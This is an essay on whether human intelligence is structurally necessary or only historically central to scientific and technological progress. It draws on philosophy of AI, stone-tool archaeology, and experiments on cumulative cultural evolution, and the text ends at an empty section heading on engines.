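# Is human intelligence necessary to scientific and technological progress, or only historically central?

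## The claim and the different things it can mean

Scientific and technological progress is the growth, over generations, of knowledge about the world and of the power to change it. Through nearly all of history, humans did this work alone, with tools from the stone axe to the electronic computer. Philosophers, scientists and engineers disagree about whether progress needs human intelligence and always will, or whether human intelligence has been central only because nothing else was available to do the work.

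The case for necessity usually starts from tools. Ada Lovelace gave an early version in 1843, when she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and people now say much the same of artificial intelligence (AI). Set out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Tools extend powers that human beings already have.
2. Every tool so far has worked on a problem that some person had framed.
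3. Therefore progress depends on human intelligence.

To frame a problem is to decide what the problem is, which concepts to state it in, and what would count as solving it. A tool is *downstream* if people use it only after, and because of, a framing that someone else supplied. In these terms, Premise 2 is that every tool so far has been downstream.

Premise 1 is roughly right, though it fits some cases less well than others. In *Science Needs Scientists*, the physicist Georgescu sorts the ways instruments help the senses. A telescope lets people see farther (extrapolation), while other devices turn sound into a picture (conversion) or detect radiation and magnetic fields, which no human sense responds to (augmentation). The word "extend" already describes that last case only loosely. For AI she proposes a further category, integration, in which a tool combines very different kinds of information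 and may begin to determine what scientists conclude.

Premise 2 has had defenders since the early days of computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) foresaw a partnership in which people would choose the goals and hypotheses, set the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He also hoped that computers would come to help with "formulative thinking" as well as with problems already formulated. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI's successes in nearly the same terms as Licklider's partnership, with people specifying the objective, defining what would validate an answer and interpreting the result.

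### One multiplication

A tiler finds that a kitchen floor is 17 tiles wide and 24 tiles long, enters 17 × 24 into a pocket calculator and gets 408.

Before the tiler touches the calculator, she has decided that she needs to know the number of tiles for the floor, rather than their price or weight. She has treated the room as a rectangle and the tiles as interchangeable, and has seen that 17 equal rows of 24 call for multiplication. When the calculator displays a numeral, she has to read it as a number of tiles. She may check it by working out that 17 × 25 is 425 and subtracting 17 to get 408. Then she orders 450, because some tiles will break. If she had keyed in 17 + 24 by mistake, the calculator would have shown 41 just as reliably, with no sign that the answer was useless for the floor.

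The philosopher Hauser (1993), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, shows how hard it is to deny that a calculator really calculates. He argues that calculating is thinking and his calculator calculates, so it thinks. Most people reject the conclusion, but they must then decide which premise to reject. One objection is that the machine does only what people tell it to do. Hauser replies that nobody can verify, except perhaps by looking inward, that people have the freedom the machine supposedly lacks. Another objection is that the calculator's symbols mean something only to us. He replies that if meaning "two" takes some link between symbol and world, a calculator that counts key presses has a link of that sort.

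Even if Hauser is right that machines can think in some modest sense, the tiler still decided what to multiply for the kitchen floor, and why. So the argument from tools depends on the premise that machines do not frame problems, rather than the premise that they cannot think.

### Necessary, or only central

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Premise 2 is about what has happened, but the conclusion, to be of much interest, must be about what could happen. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on a further premise, that only a human mind could frame a problem.

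The two readings of "depends" differ on whether progress would continue if human minds were removed and any substitute were allowed. A substitute is anything other than a human mind that can do a given part of the work. If progress would stop with every substitute, human intelligence is a *structural necessity*. If it would continue with some substitute, human intelligence has only *historical centrality*, meaning that progress has in fact relied on it but could rely on something else.

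Without the clause about substitutes, the test would be trivial. Both sides would agree that progress would have stopped if everyone had disappeared in 1750, since nothing else could have taken over. The substitute does not have to exist yet. Structural necessity is a very strong claim because it covers every possible substitute, so a single possible non-human researcher would refute it.

Many people who say that AI cannot replace scientists mean only that no adequate substitute exists today, which is a much weaker claim. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues along these lines that the successes so far do not show that human judgment is dispensable, or that the same methods could reproduce it. The weaker claim could be true one year and false a few years later. It is compatible with historical centrality and lends little support to structural necessity.

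### Four kinds of dependence

The word "depends" hides a further ambiguity, and the counterfactual test gives different results for its different senses.

Causal dependence means that people do the work and it would not get done without them. Whether this is true is a factual question, and the answer can change. In *The Death Of The Scientist*, the astrobiologist Walker argues that current AI operates only within schemes of representation that people give it, and that building a new framework when the old one fails is "so far, uniquely human", which limits the claim to the time of writing.

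Dependence by origin means that people made the tool or supplied what it learned from. In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which could not have succeeded without the protein structures that people had already worked out. The result of the test depends on when people are removed. Without people to build it, the machine would not exist, but how far it would get if they were removed afterwards is an open question.

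Dependence by purpose means that people set the goals, even if a machine carries out every step of an investigation on their behalf. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) takes this further than most, arguing that even an AI that perfectly predicted what people value should not choose their research questions for them, just as a perfect election forecast could not replace the vote. The paper's reason is that the choice gets its authority from people having deliberated.

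Dependence by definition means that human understanding is part of what the word "science" or "proof" means. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take this line about the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026. They favor an ideal of proof as something that people can grasp and share with one another. The counterfactual test cannot refute a claim of this kind, because nothing a machine achieved without people would count as science. But the claim also leaves open whether new vaccines would keep arriving without people.

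Heidari and Mohseni illustrate the difference by imagining an oracle that answers any question correctly, with a vaccine or a machine-checkable proof, but never explains why the answer is right. They argue that people in such a world would have knowledge but would have lost something that science exists to provide. Two people could agree on all the facts about this world and still disagree about whether progress had stalled, because one cares about the vaccine and the other about the explanation.

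Writers often conflate these senses. The Live Science article argues that AI cannot replace scientists because AlphaFold relied on training data that humans produced and because science is a distinctly human enterprise. An AI that learned from its own experiments would weaken the first reason but not the second.

### Whose intelligence

"Human" is as loose a word as "depends". The claim can be about a particular individual, some human or other, the human species, or any intelligence at all. The tiler herself is not necessary to the floor, since a neighbour could count the tiles; the claim about some human is that somebody had to count them. The claim about the species concerns the whole collective, with its languages, schools and division of labour, in which no one person needs to understand everything. The broadest claim is only that something intelligent must do the framing, whatever it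 is made of.

Little of the claim holds if it refers to the intelligence of a single person. The AI researcher Togelius (2021), in *Copernican revolutions of the mind*, points out that any one person can do only a tiny share of what humanity can do, and that no unaided person can do some tasks, such as factoring large numbers. Togelius rejects the objection that a person with enough paper could in principle carry out a computer's instructions by hand, because that would be a system of a human plus filing cabinets, and the human would die before finishing a serious computation.

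It is harder to show that progress needs human intelligence than that it needs intelligence of some kind. If every past problem needed someone to frame it, that fits both claims equally well, because humans were the only candidates. Singling out humans therefore requires a separate reason. Heidari and Mohseni raise this difficulty against their own view, asking why the community that understands must be human if AI systems can explain and criticise scientific claims. They reply that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans hold it. They set aside whether machines might one day have ends of their own that science should serve, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously will want a further reason why the understanding must be human.

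### One more tool, or something else

Those who call AI one more tool extend the argument from tools to the present, as Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, does in Hardcore Software's *From Typewriters to Transformers*. He argues that every tool automates some task and lets people work at a higher level of abstraction, and that every such step has met the complaint that users will lose the fundamentals. Teachers opposed typewriters and calculators. When his university let computer science students skip electrical engineering, critics said that they would never truly understand computers, and Sinofsky thinks the critics were wrong. A carpenter with a nail gun still understands roofing. A reader's comment under the essay objects that earlier tools automated manual processes, whereas AI may automate thinking itself. A carpenter with a nail gun still decides whether to build a roof,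 but people dispute whether humans using AI will still frame the problems, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the position more carefully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the label does not belittle AI. They also distinguish between "AI is a tool" as a description of present systems, as a prediction about the foreseeable future, and as a prescription that people should stay in control. The prescription is not evidence that human intelligence is necessary. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since there would be little need to urge people to keep control of something that could do nothing without them. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) also wants people "at the helm", arguing that machines "currently" lack forethought, intention and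 self-reflection. She is arguing against the historian Yuval Harari, who calls AI an agent, the first technology able to make decisions and invent ideas by itself.

Others grant machines more but still say that science needs scientists. Georgescu accepts that AI will probably bring more discoveries, but denies that discovering is understanding. She draws on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible when scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. Two readers of her essay asked what would be missing if a further layer of AI could use the theory fruitfully. Skilled use doesn't in itself require a human user. De Regt's criterion requires one only because it specifies "scientists", so this is again dependence by definition.

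*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), by Tanya Klowden, who comes from the study of art, and the mathematician Terence Tao, stands somewhat apart from both camps. Klowden and Tao call AI a natural evolution of human tools, but they explain why it may differ from earlier ones. Past automation mostly affected secondary parts of a profession, such as communicating results. The printing press transformed how ideas spread, but it did little to change what people thought an idea was, and people still had to produce the ideas. Modern AI can automate large parts of the creative process, so it can produce the outward form of a proof or a picture without the thought that used to be needed. For example, a program can now paint a pleasing landscape that no particular place inspired. A person typically still writes the opening instruction, but Klowden and Tao note that machines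 can largely take over this step too.

Klowden and Tao then suppose that machines match or exceed experts in every practical respect, and reject three possible responses. The first is to retreat into technique and treat mathematics as the manipulation of symbols by rules, where a result either meets the specification or does not, no matter who produced it. This gives no guidance on what to investigate out of curiosity or how to motivate students. The second is to grant human intellect an ineffable special status that no machine's performance could earn. They compare this to a "god of the gaps", with an ever-shorter list of things that only people can do. The third is to declare human thought obsolete and hand everything over to machines, which risks people losing the ability even to monitor what the machines are doing.

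They look to chess for a middle way. No grandmaster has been able to beat the best engines for decades, yet people play as keenly as ever and train with the engines. This shows that a human activity can keep its value after people stop being the best at it. It is only partly reassuring as a precedent for science, though, because chess exists for its players, while vaccines don't exist for the sake of immunologists.

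They suggest a "Copernican view", in which human intelligence may be one kind among several, just as the Earth proved to be one planet among many rather than the centre of the universe. On this view, artificial intelligence belongs to the same basic category as human intelligence despite large differences. Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, likewise describe AI as a further challenge to human centrality after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud, and deny that it is "merely a tool".

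The metaphor counts against giving human minds a privileged status, but it does not show that anything else can do what they do. Venus is not habitable just because the Earth is one planet among many. Togelius, who had used the same image five years earlier, suspects that intelligences differ in quality and that one does not generally include all the abilities of another. If so, human minds might keep a role that nothing else fills, without being central.

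The Copernican view also doesn't stop Klowden and Tao from insisting that AI remain human-centred. People can accept that the Earth has no special place in the universe and still put it first, because they live there. That is a claim about what people should care about, and it would hold even if machines could do all the research. Tao argues similarly in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which assumes capable machines for the sake of argument and asks what mathematics is for. He concludes that a proof no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even after a computer has verified it. He offers this as a rule for what mathematicians should publish, and someone who believed only that human intelligence has been historically central could consistently accept it.

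## What stone tools show about the minds that made them

Lists of tools used on problems people had already posed usually start with the stone axe, but the evidence for such a problem is thinnest there, because archaeologists can only infer the makers' aims from the stones. Premise 2 holds from the beginning only if the earliest toolmakers were human and had a problem in mind when they struck the stone, and both points are open to doubt.

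### Striking a flake

A knapper (someone who works stone by striking it) holds a lump of stone, called the core, in one hand and hits it near the rim with a hammerstone. The blow should land on a fairly flat surface, the platform, where the platform meets the side of the core at less than 90 degrees. In flint, basalt or glass, a crack then runs just under the side of the core and frees a thin, sharp-edged flake. This kind of break, called conchoidal fracture, leaves a swelling on the flake, the bulb of percussion, below the point of impact.

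*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* breaks stone toolmaking into nested actions. To make a flake in the Oldowan style, the earliest widespread style of toolmaking, the maker positions the core, grips the hammerstone and strikes. Much later, toolmakers also prepared the striking platform first, which raised the number of nested levels from four to six. Preparing a platform is better evidence of a plan than striking a flake, because the small preparatory blows produce nothing useful themselves.

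It is hard to say how much thought the simple version needs. Moore and Perston (2016) point out in *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools* that archaeologists judge the minds of ancient knappers largely by analogy with skilled modern knappers, and so may be projecting modern ways of solving problems onto the ancient ones.

### The oldest known tools

In 2011 archaeologists surveying the west side of Lake Turkana, in Kenya, found flaked stones at a site they named Lomekwi 3. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues (2015) describe about 150 pieces, 19 of them still in place in the sediment, in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*. They used beds of volcanic ash and traces of past reversals in the Earth's magnetic field to date the layer to 3.3 million years ago, which made the tools 700,000 years older than any then known. Some are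 heavy. One core in the African Fossils online collection weighs 1.84 kg, and its maker worked it by swinging it against a stone on the ground, a method called the passive hammer technique.

The Lomekwi tools are about half a million years older than the earliest known member of our own genus, *Homo*, which upset the assumption that only *Homo* had made the mental leap to striking off sharp flakes. Archaeologists came to suppose this after Louis Leakey and two colleagues named a new species, *Homo habilis* or "handy man", in 1964 from fossils at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, where Oldowan tools had also turned up. Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya* reports that the Lomekwi site has yielded no fossils of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). The usual candidates for the toolmakers are *Kenyanthropus platyops*, known from fossils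 nearby, and *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the skeleton called Lucy. According to *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Their Comparison*, no hominin known from that time had a brain larger than a living African ape's.

Later finds have not restored support for the old view. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) counts up to 15 hominin species that overlap in time with the Oldowan. At Nyayanga in Kenya, the teeth found with tools about 2.9 million years old belong to *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed side branch of the hominin family. Extrapolating from the dates of known sites, Key estimates that deliberate flaking began about 3.9 million years ago, but warns that such estimates look more precise than they are.

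Some signs suggest that early makers knew what they wanted. At Namorotukunan, also in Kenya, archaeologists spent ten years uncovering some 1,300 flakes, hammerstones and cores, with the same kinds of tools in three separate layers. BBC News' *Stone tool discovery suggests very first humans were inventors* reports that the makers chose many of the stones for their quality. The similarity between layers is harder to interpret. Hawks, in *What explains the long stasis of Oldowan sites?*, imagines chimpanzees cracking nuts in one place over hundreds of thousands of years. Groups would die out or lose the habit, and later ones would bring it back from elsewhere or invent it again. The stones they left could easily look like the product of one unbroken tradition.

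### Flakes made by accident

Wild bearded capuchin monkeys in Serra da Capivara National Park, Brazil, pound stones against other stones. Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues (2016), in *Wild monkeys flake stone tools*, report that the monkeys break the stones on purpose but do not intend to make the sharp flakes that come off. Morton (2017), in *Monkeys smash stone tool theories*, writes that the monkeys may be trying to eat minerals in the rock and that they make no further use of the flakes, about half of which show conchoidal fracture.

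A larger collection comes from long-tailed macaques at Lobi Bay in Thailand, which crack oil palm nuts with stone hammers on stone anvils. *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,119 pieces of stone gathered from 40 nut-cracking spots, including 219 whole or broken flakes and 27 hammerstones that had lost an average of seven flakes each. Nobody has seen the macaques use a flake.

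To test how well these flakes would pass for hominin work, the researchers randomly replaced some of the flakes in collections from Oldowan sites with macaque ones, raising the share until the mixture differed statistically from the original. The paper gives the limit as 20 to 30 per cent in its discussion but 30 to 70 per cent in its results. On either figure, museum collections could contain many unrecognised flakes that were made by accident. Proffitt and colleagues conclude that archaeologists who had not watched the monkeys would probably have taken the Lobi Bay stones for deliberate work.

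Several traits that archaeologists had relied on did not separate deliberate flakes from accidental ones, including the angle of the platform and the number and direction of earlier scars. Deliberate flakes did tend to be larger and longer, with more cutting edge for their weight and more preparation of the platform. Lomekwi fits this pattern on size, with flakes more than 10 cm long, whereas the longest complete macaque flake measured under 8 cm. But size is weak evidence of intention, since a stronger animal pounding with heavier stones would also knock off bigger flakes. The evidence for the Oldowan is better, because cut marks on animal bones show that hominins butchered with flakes, whether or not the flakes were made deliberately. Smithsonian Magazine's *Stone flakes made by monkeys raise questions about early human tools* quotes Proffitt, who does not go so far as to call all the old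 material unintentional.

The monkeys' tool use also suggests how deliberate flaking could have begun. In Scientific American's *What Stone-Wielding Macaques Can Tell Us about Early Human Tool Use*, Proffitt suggests that hominins cracking nuts may have produced sharp flakes by accident and later started making them on purpose. Key reports a different proposal, that hominins first used sharp stones that had broken naturally. In both accounts, sharp edges existed before anyone set out to make one. Someone still had to notice that a broken stone could cut, which is a kind of framing, but the object was already there. In the tiler's case, by contrast, the need to multiply came before the calculator.

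### The handaxe

Around 1.76 million years ago hominins began making handaxes, stones flaked on both faces into a long point or an oval with a cutting edge. Archaeologists call this toolmaking tradition the Acheulean. Its makers, *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, left several hundred thousand handaxes across Africa, Europe and Asia, the last of them between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. The basic form hardly changed over that time.

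Nearly all archaeologists suppose that the makers of Acheulean handaxes learned the form from one another. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) object in *The Acheulean handaxe* that nobody had tested this, and argue that the form may have been at least partly under genetic control.

Corbey and colleagues base one of their arguments on copying errors. In experiments, people who copy an object miss its dimensions by 3 to 5 per cent, and the errors compound as each person copies the previous copy. Suppose every copy comes out about 3 per cent too long or too short, at random, and nobody corrects the drift. After *n* copies the typical drift, on a logarithmic scale, is 0.03 × √*n*. After 1,000 generations this is about 0.95, so a typical handaxe would have grown to about 2.6 times its original length (e^0.95 ≈ 2.6) or shrunk by the same factor. The Acheulean lasted about 100,000 generations.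 Corbey and colleagues cite a study that found that real handaxes vary less in size than accumulated copying error would produce.

They add that a learned tool should change with climate and habitat, but handaxes did not. They also point to handaxes found in China, 1,500 km beyond the tool's supposed limit. If the know-how was genetic, a population could have carried it unused until suitable stone was available.

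Partly inherited behaviour can produce elaborate structures. Long-tailed tits build domed nests from thousands of pieces of lichen, moss and spider's web, using inherited routines and some individual learning. Each stage prompts the next, so the bird needn't picture the finished nest. Corbey and colleagues suggest that hominins inherited comparable toolmaking routines, such as working from the tip down and keeping the two sides symmetrical, and combined them with manual skill and some grasp of cause and effect. They also think it plausible that the behaviour was first learned and later became innate, as selection favoured individuals who needed less learning (the Baldwin effect).

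In the main reply, *Less of a bird's song than a hard rock ensemble*, Hosfield, Cole and McNabb (2018) see no reason why a hand-held butchery knife should change with the climate. They point out that 87.6 per cent of a sample of 3,556 handaxes are between 50 and 110 mm wide, about the width people today find comfortable to hold. This also weakens the argument from copying errors. Corbey and colleagues maintain that such errors would build up however closely the form was tied to a function, but errors that stop the tool working would not, because someone whose handaxe no longer fits the hand will make the next one smaller. The low variation is therefore evidence against uncorrected copying, but not against social learning in which makers correct their errors.

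Birds provide evidence on this side too. In *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*, Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki (2018) estimate that swamp sparrows learn song syllables with an error rate of under 2 per cent and a bias towards the common ones. They also estimate that a syllable could often last for more than 500 years, though this is still far less than a million and a half years.

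Local habits are harder for the genetic account to explain. At Boxgrove in southern England, about half a million years ago, knappers finished an unusually large share of their handaxes with a tranchet blow, which takes a flake off the tip to sharpen it. The land surface they worked on was exposed for only 75 to 100 years. Hosfield and colleagues write that "there is surely no gene for tranchet blows". They are probably right, but this shows only that the makers learned such details from one another, and Corbey and colleagues already allow for social learning to fine-tune an inherited design.

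In a later reply, *Further Thoughts on Genetic Arguments for Handaxes*, McNabb concedes that archaeologists never independently tested the cultural view, and that genetic routines can yield complex structures. But young hominins grew up watching adults make and use handaxes, and McNabb thinks nothing they knew about the tool can be separated from that setting. McNabb also holds that Acheulean knappers were the first to impose a preconceived form on stone, rather than let a form emerge as they worked. According to McNabb's summary, Thomas Wynn and John Gowlett think the shape follows from what any large hand-held cutter needs, such as a rounded butt, a point and enough weight in the right place. If they are right, handaxes from Kenya and England could look alike without their makers sharing a mental picture. In 2026, Key still treats handaxe making as a learned skill, and suggests that effective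 teaching may have kept it stable.

Whether toolmakers copied the routine or inherited it matters less to the argument from tools than one might expect, because a youngster who copied an adult had no more need to frame the problem than one who inherited the routine. If anyone did frame it, it was whoever first figured out that a long two-sided edge would work, and neither side of the dispute can identify that step in the archaeological record.

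### Beyond what one individual could invent

Copying also matters because it can let know-how build up over generations beyond what any individual could invent alone, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. Paige and Perreault (2024) tried to date its beginning in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*. They counted the steps, or procedural units, in each way of making stone tools, as ASU News explains in *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Their baseline for what toolmakers can manage without cumulative culture came from the tools of other primates, from inexperienced modern knappers and from random flaking, and it ranged from one to six steps.

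Between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago, the number of steps in hominin toolmaking stayed within the baseline range. From then until about 600,000 years ago, toolmaking took four to seven steps, at most slightly above the baseline. The count then rose quickly to between five and 18, and Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins had come to depend on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

The date is better treated as the latest plausible start of cumulative culture than as its actual beginning. Modern novices have much larger brains than early hominins did, so they can probably reinvent more. A four-step method that a student rediscovers in an afternoon may have been beyond *Australopithecus* without help. Most wooden tools have also rotted away, so earlier evidence may be lost. Some researchers place cumulative culture as far back as the Oldowan, although *Early knapping techniques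 do not necessitate cultural transmission* argues that the earliest methods did not have to be passed on. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* agrees with a Middle Pleistocene date, finding the earliest evidence in late Acheulean tools that are very hard to learn to make alone. There are also doubts about counts of this kind. *Complexity and technological evolution*, which discusses an earlier count of stone-tool complexity by Perreault, says that no known dataset was good enough to test whether technologies in general grow more complex.

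The later techniques do show planning, whatever their exact date. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* describes the Levallois method, in which the knapper removes some flakes only to prepare for removing others, until a single last blow frees the finished tool. The knapper has to know what a ready core looks like, and so has some standard for success before the tool exists. Composite tools also took planning, because the maker had to join a stone blade to a handle, sometimes with an adhesive that had to be heated carefully.

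Yet no one in a cumulative tradition has to conceive of the whole. Paige and Perreault include "lucky errors" among the things that build up over generations, and in modern experiments people have improved a device without understanding how it worked.

### What "human framing" can mean here

If "human" means *Homo sapiens*, humans did not frame the problems behind most of the stone-tool record. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, about a tenth of the time since Lomekwi. Even the rise in complexity 600,000 years ago may predate the split between the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans. The claim holds if "human" covers every hominin, but that includes several genera, some with ape-sized brains, so we would learn little from it about what is special to human intelligence.

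"Framing" raises the same difficulty. A macaque that puts a nut on an anvil and hits it presumably wants the nut open and can tell when it is. If that counts as framing a problem, monkeys do it, and the reference to persons in Premise 2 is wrong. If framing also requires deciding in advance what the tool should be like and what would count as good enough, the evidence for it is fairly secure for prepared cores and tools with handles, disputed for handaxes, and very limited for the Lomekwi flakes.

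A defender of the argument from tools might answer that "stone axe" always meant the farmer's axe, which had a handle and a polished blade and was made by people like us to clear trees. Premise 2 is very likely true of that axe, but farming is only about 12,000 years old. Even if the defender adds prepared cores and older tools with handles, the claim covers roughly the last few hundred thousand years, and the nearly three million years of toolmaking before that do not support it.

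The macaques leave their flakes where they fall, and as far as anyone knows, only hominins have developed such flakes into a growing technology. The monkeys therefore do not show that progress can happen without hominins either. This supports the view that the hominin line as a whole was historically central, and most of its toolmaking history came before our species existed.

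## Tools that worked before anyone understood them

If Premise 2 is right, the framing comes before the tool. This order is hard to establish for stone tools because nobody can question the people who made them. The evidence is better for later techniques. Experimenters can watch people improve a device in the laboratory, and historians can often date both a machine and the theory that explains it, and quite often find that the machine is older.

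### Improvement by trial and copying

A technique can improve without anyone understanding it if people carry it out in slightly different ways, some versions work better, and learners copy those versions more often. The psychologist Donald Campbell called this blind variation and selective retention. "Blind" means that whoever makes a change doesn't know beforehand whether it will help. The change need not be random, and its maker may have a confident but mistaken reason for it.

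Simple arithmetic shows how much a tool can improve without anyone understanding it. Suppose every possible design for a bow has a score, that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that similar designs needn't have similar scores. Each bowmaker tries one new design and passes on the better of that design and the inherited one. After *n* designs, the best so far will score 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 50 after one design, 83 after five and 96 after 25. In this imaginary case there is nothing general to learn about bows, so the gain comes entirely from keeping the better version. If the bowmakers passed on designs without regard to their scores, the average would stay at 50.

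Real learners can approximate this rule by copying whoever seems most successful, which Derex (2026) calls payoff-biased learning in *Cumulative Culture*. Real bows do have patterns to learn, but the patterns are hard to grasp because the parts interact. For example, adjusting the string to speed up the arrow may also increase vibration and make the bow worse overall (Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*).

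Two anthropologists, Jacob Harris and Brian Wood, lived for several months with Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and interviewed them to find out how much they understood about the bows they make and use (Arizona State University, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). The Hadza understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, yet their bows work well. Interviews may miss knowledge that a craftsman can use but can't put into words, so the Hadza probably know at least as much as the study found.

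### A wheel on a ramp

In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published a laboratory test of the idea with French students in Lille. The students had to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping one-metre track. Each of its four spokes carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. Each student had five tries. The students formed 14 chains of five, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Students earned more if the next person in the chain also did well, so they had a reason to leave good settings behind.

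Two things determine how fast such a wheel goes. Weights close to the hub lower its moment of inertia (its resistance to being set spinning), so it gathers speed more easily. Weights placed off-centre, towards the top and the downhill side, give it a push at the start. But moving a weight outwards also raises the inertia, so the best setting is a compromise that few people would guess.

On their last try, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres per hour. The fifth students averaged 145.7, against a possible maximum of about 154, so four handovers had closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap to the maximum. After the tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which would be faster, or that they would be equally fast. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47. Guessing would give about 3.3, so the students understood something. But the fifth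 students understood no more than the first, even though their wheels were faster.

In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and balance. Those who inherited a theory about inertia did better on questions about inertia and worse on questions about balance, and the reverse was true for those who inherited a theory about balance. *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) later found that inherited theories narrowed what people tried, whether or not the theories were accurate.

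Inherited designs can also constrain engineers. Derex and colleagues give the example of turbine blades in engines. An early, arbitrary decision about where to attach the blades caused the disc that holds them to overheat, which forced engineers to use a heavier, costlier and less reliable steel. The engineers had inherited part of the framing along with the design. People can inherit a framing without examining it, and it may then hold them back, even though defenders of Premise 2 usually treat framing as the insightful part of the work.

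### Was there reasoning all the same?

Osiurak and Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* that research on cumulative culture has concentrated on social skills such as imitation and teaching, and neglected technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects behave. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* proposes that learners use this reasoning to reconstruct what their predecessors were doing rather than copy it blindly, and that this is why different learners converge on good solutions.

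Osiurak's team also suspected a flaw in the Lille test. "No difference" was never the right answer, but students who expected the three answers to come up equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how the team rebuilt the apparatus in Lyon, wrote new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed.

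A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), they report that speed again rose along the chains. They too had dropped the "no difference" option, yet scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to speed, so that option is unlikely to fully explain the flat scores in Lille. The written theories did improve over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. That criticism is fair, but someone who understood inertia should still be able to pick out the wheel with its weights near the hub.

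None of these experiments could show whether understanding was needed. If understanding and speed rise together, the understanding may have produced the speed, or people may have learned from watching fast wheels. Saral and colleagues therefore varied what there was to understand. In two online experiments, they put 900 people in chains of five and used three versions of the task. Some people adjusted weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders that had the same payoffs as the wheel, but were not told about a wheel. For the rest, each slider setting had a fixed payment drawn at random, so there was no pattern to find, as with the imaginary bows.

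Earnings rose along the chains in every version. In the first experiment, where a single try could earn at most 40 pence, they rose by about 1.3 pence per generation with random payments. People whose sliders followed a pattern earned about 11 pence more per try than those with random payments. Part of this advantage was there from the start, because beginners tend to set all the sliders alike, and balanced settings happen to suit the wheel. A second experiment used a lopsided wheel and the opposite goal, to roll as slowly as possible without getting stuck. The advantage shrank to about 4 pence and came mostly from the first three generations. People who knew that the sliders were weights on a wheel did not earn more in either experiment.

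So reasoning helped, especially early on, but improvement did not depend on it. This is the best evidence so far that a purely blind process can work among people, but it does not show that people normally rely on one. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Olivier Morin says that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding, and that learners "do not tinker at random". The Lille students, for example, avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in every respect. Heyes argues in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding* that the dispute is poorly defined, because "technical reasoning" sometimes means ordinary reasoning about physical things and sometimes a special way of thinking, and because researchers who emphasise copying have said little about what goes on in a copier's mind.

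Understanding matters more when conditions change. In parts of South America, people make bitter manioc safe to eat through a long series of steps, and they can't explain what several of the steps are for. The method works as long as the plant, the water and the tools stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone adapting a technique to new materials will often need to know why it worked.

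The experimenters had defined most of the problem before the first participant began. They had built the wheel, decided that faster was better and displayed the speed after every try. The participants could manage without understanding the wheel partly because the experimenters had already turned the problem into a search with a score. No chain of students could have made a change outside that search, such as oiling the axle.

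Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, accepts a limit of this kind. He distinguishes between making better use of the physical effects a tool already exploits and bringing in a new effect. The wheel experiments test only the first. A chimpanzee that sharpens a branch with its teeth eventually reaches a limit, because biting crushes and wets the fibres. A sharp stone can make a sharper point. Likewise, early bicycle makers fitted ever larger front wheels to gain speed, until the machines became dangerously unstable. The chain drive removed the need for such a large wheel. Near the limit, most changes make things worse, and *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* suggests, based on a tournament between learning strategies, that copying without question may then be sensible.

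New effects can also turn up by accident. Derex suggests that early hominins who carried fire around to clear land would have noticed, without looking for it, that fire hardens wood and makes some foods easier to digest. If so, nobody had to set out to harden wood, though somebody had to recognize that hard wood was useful.

### Engines before thermodynamics

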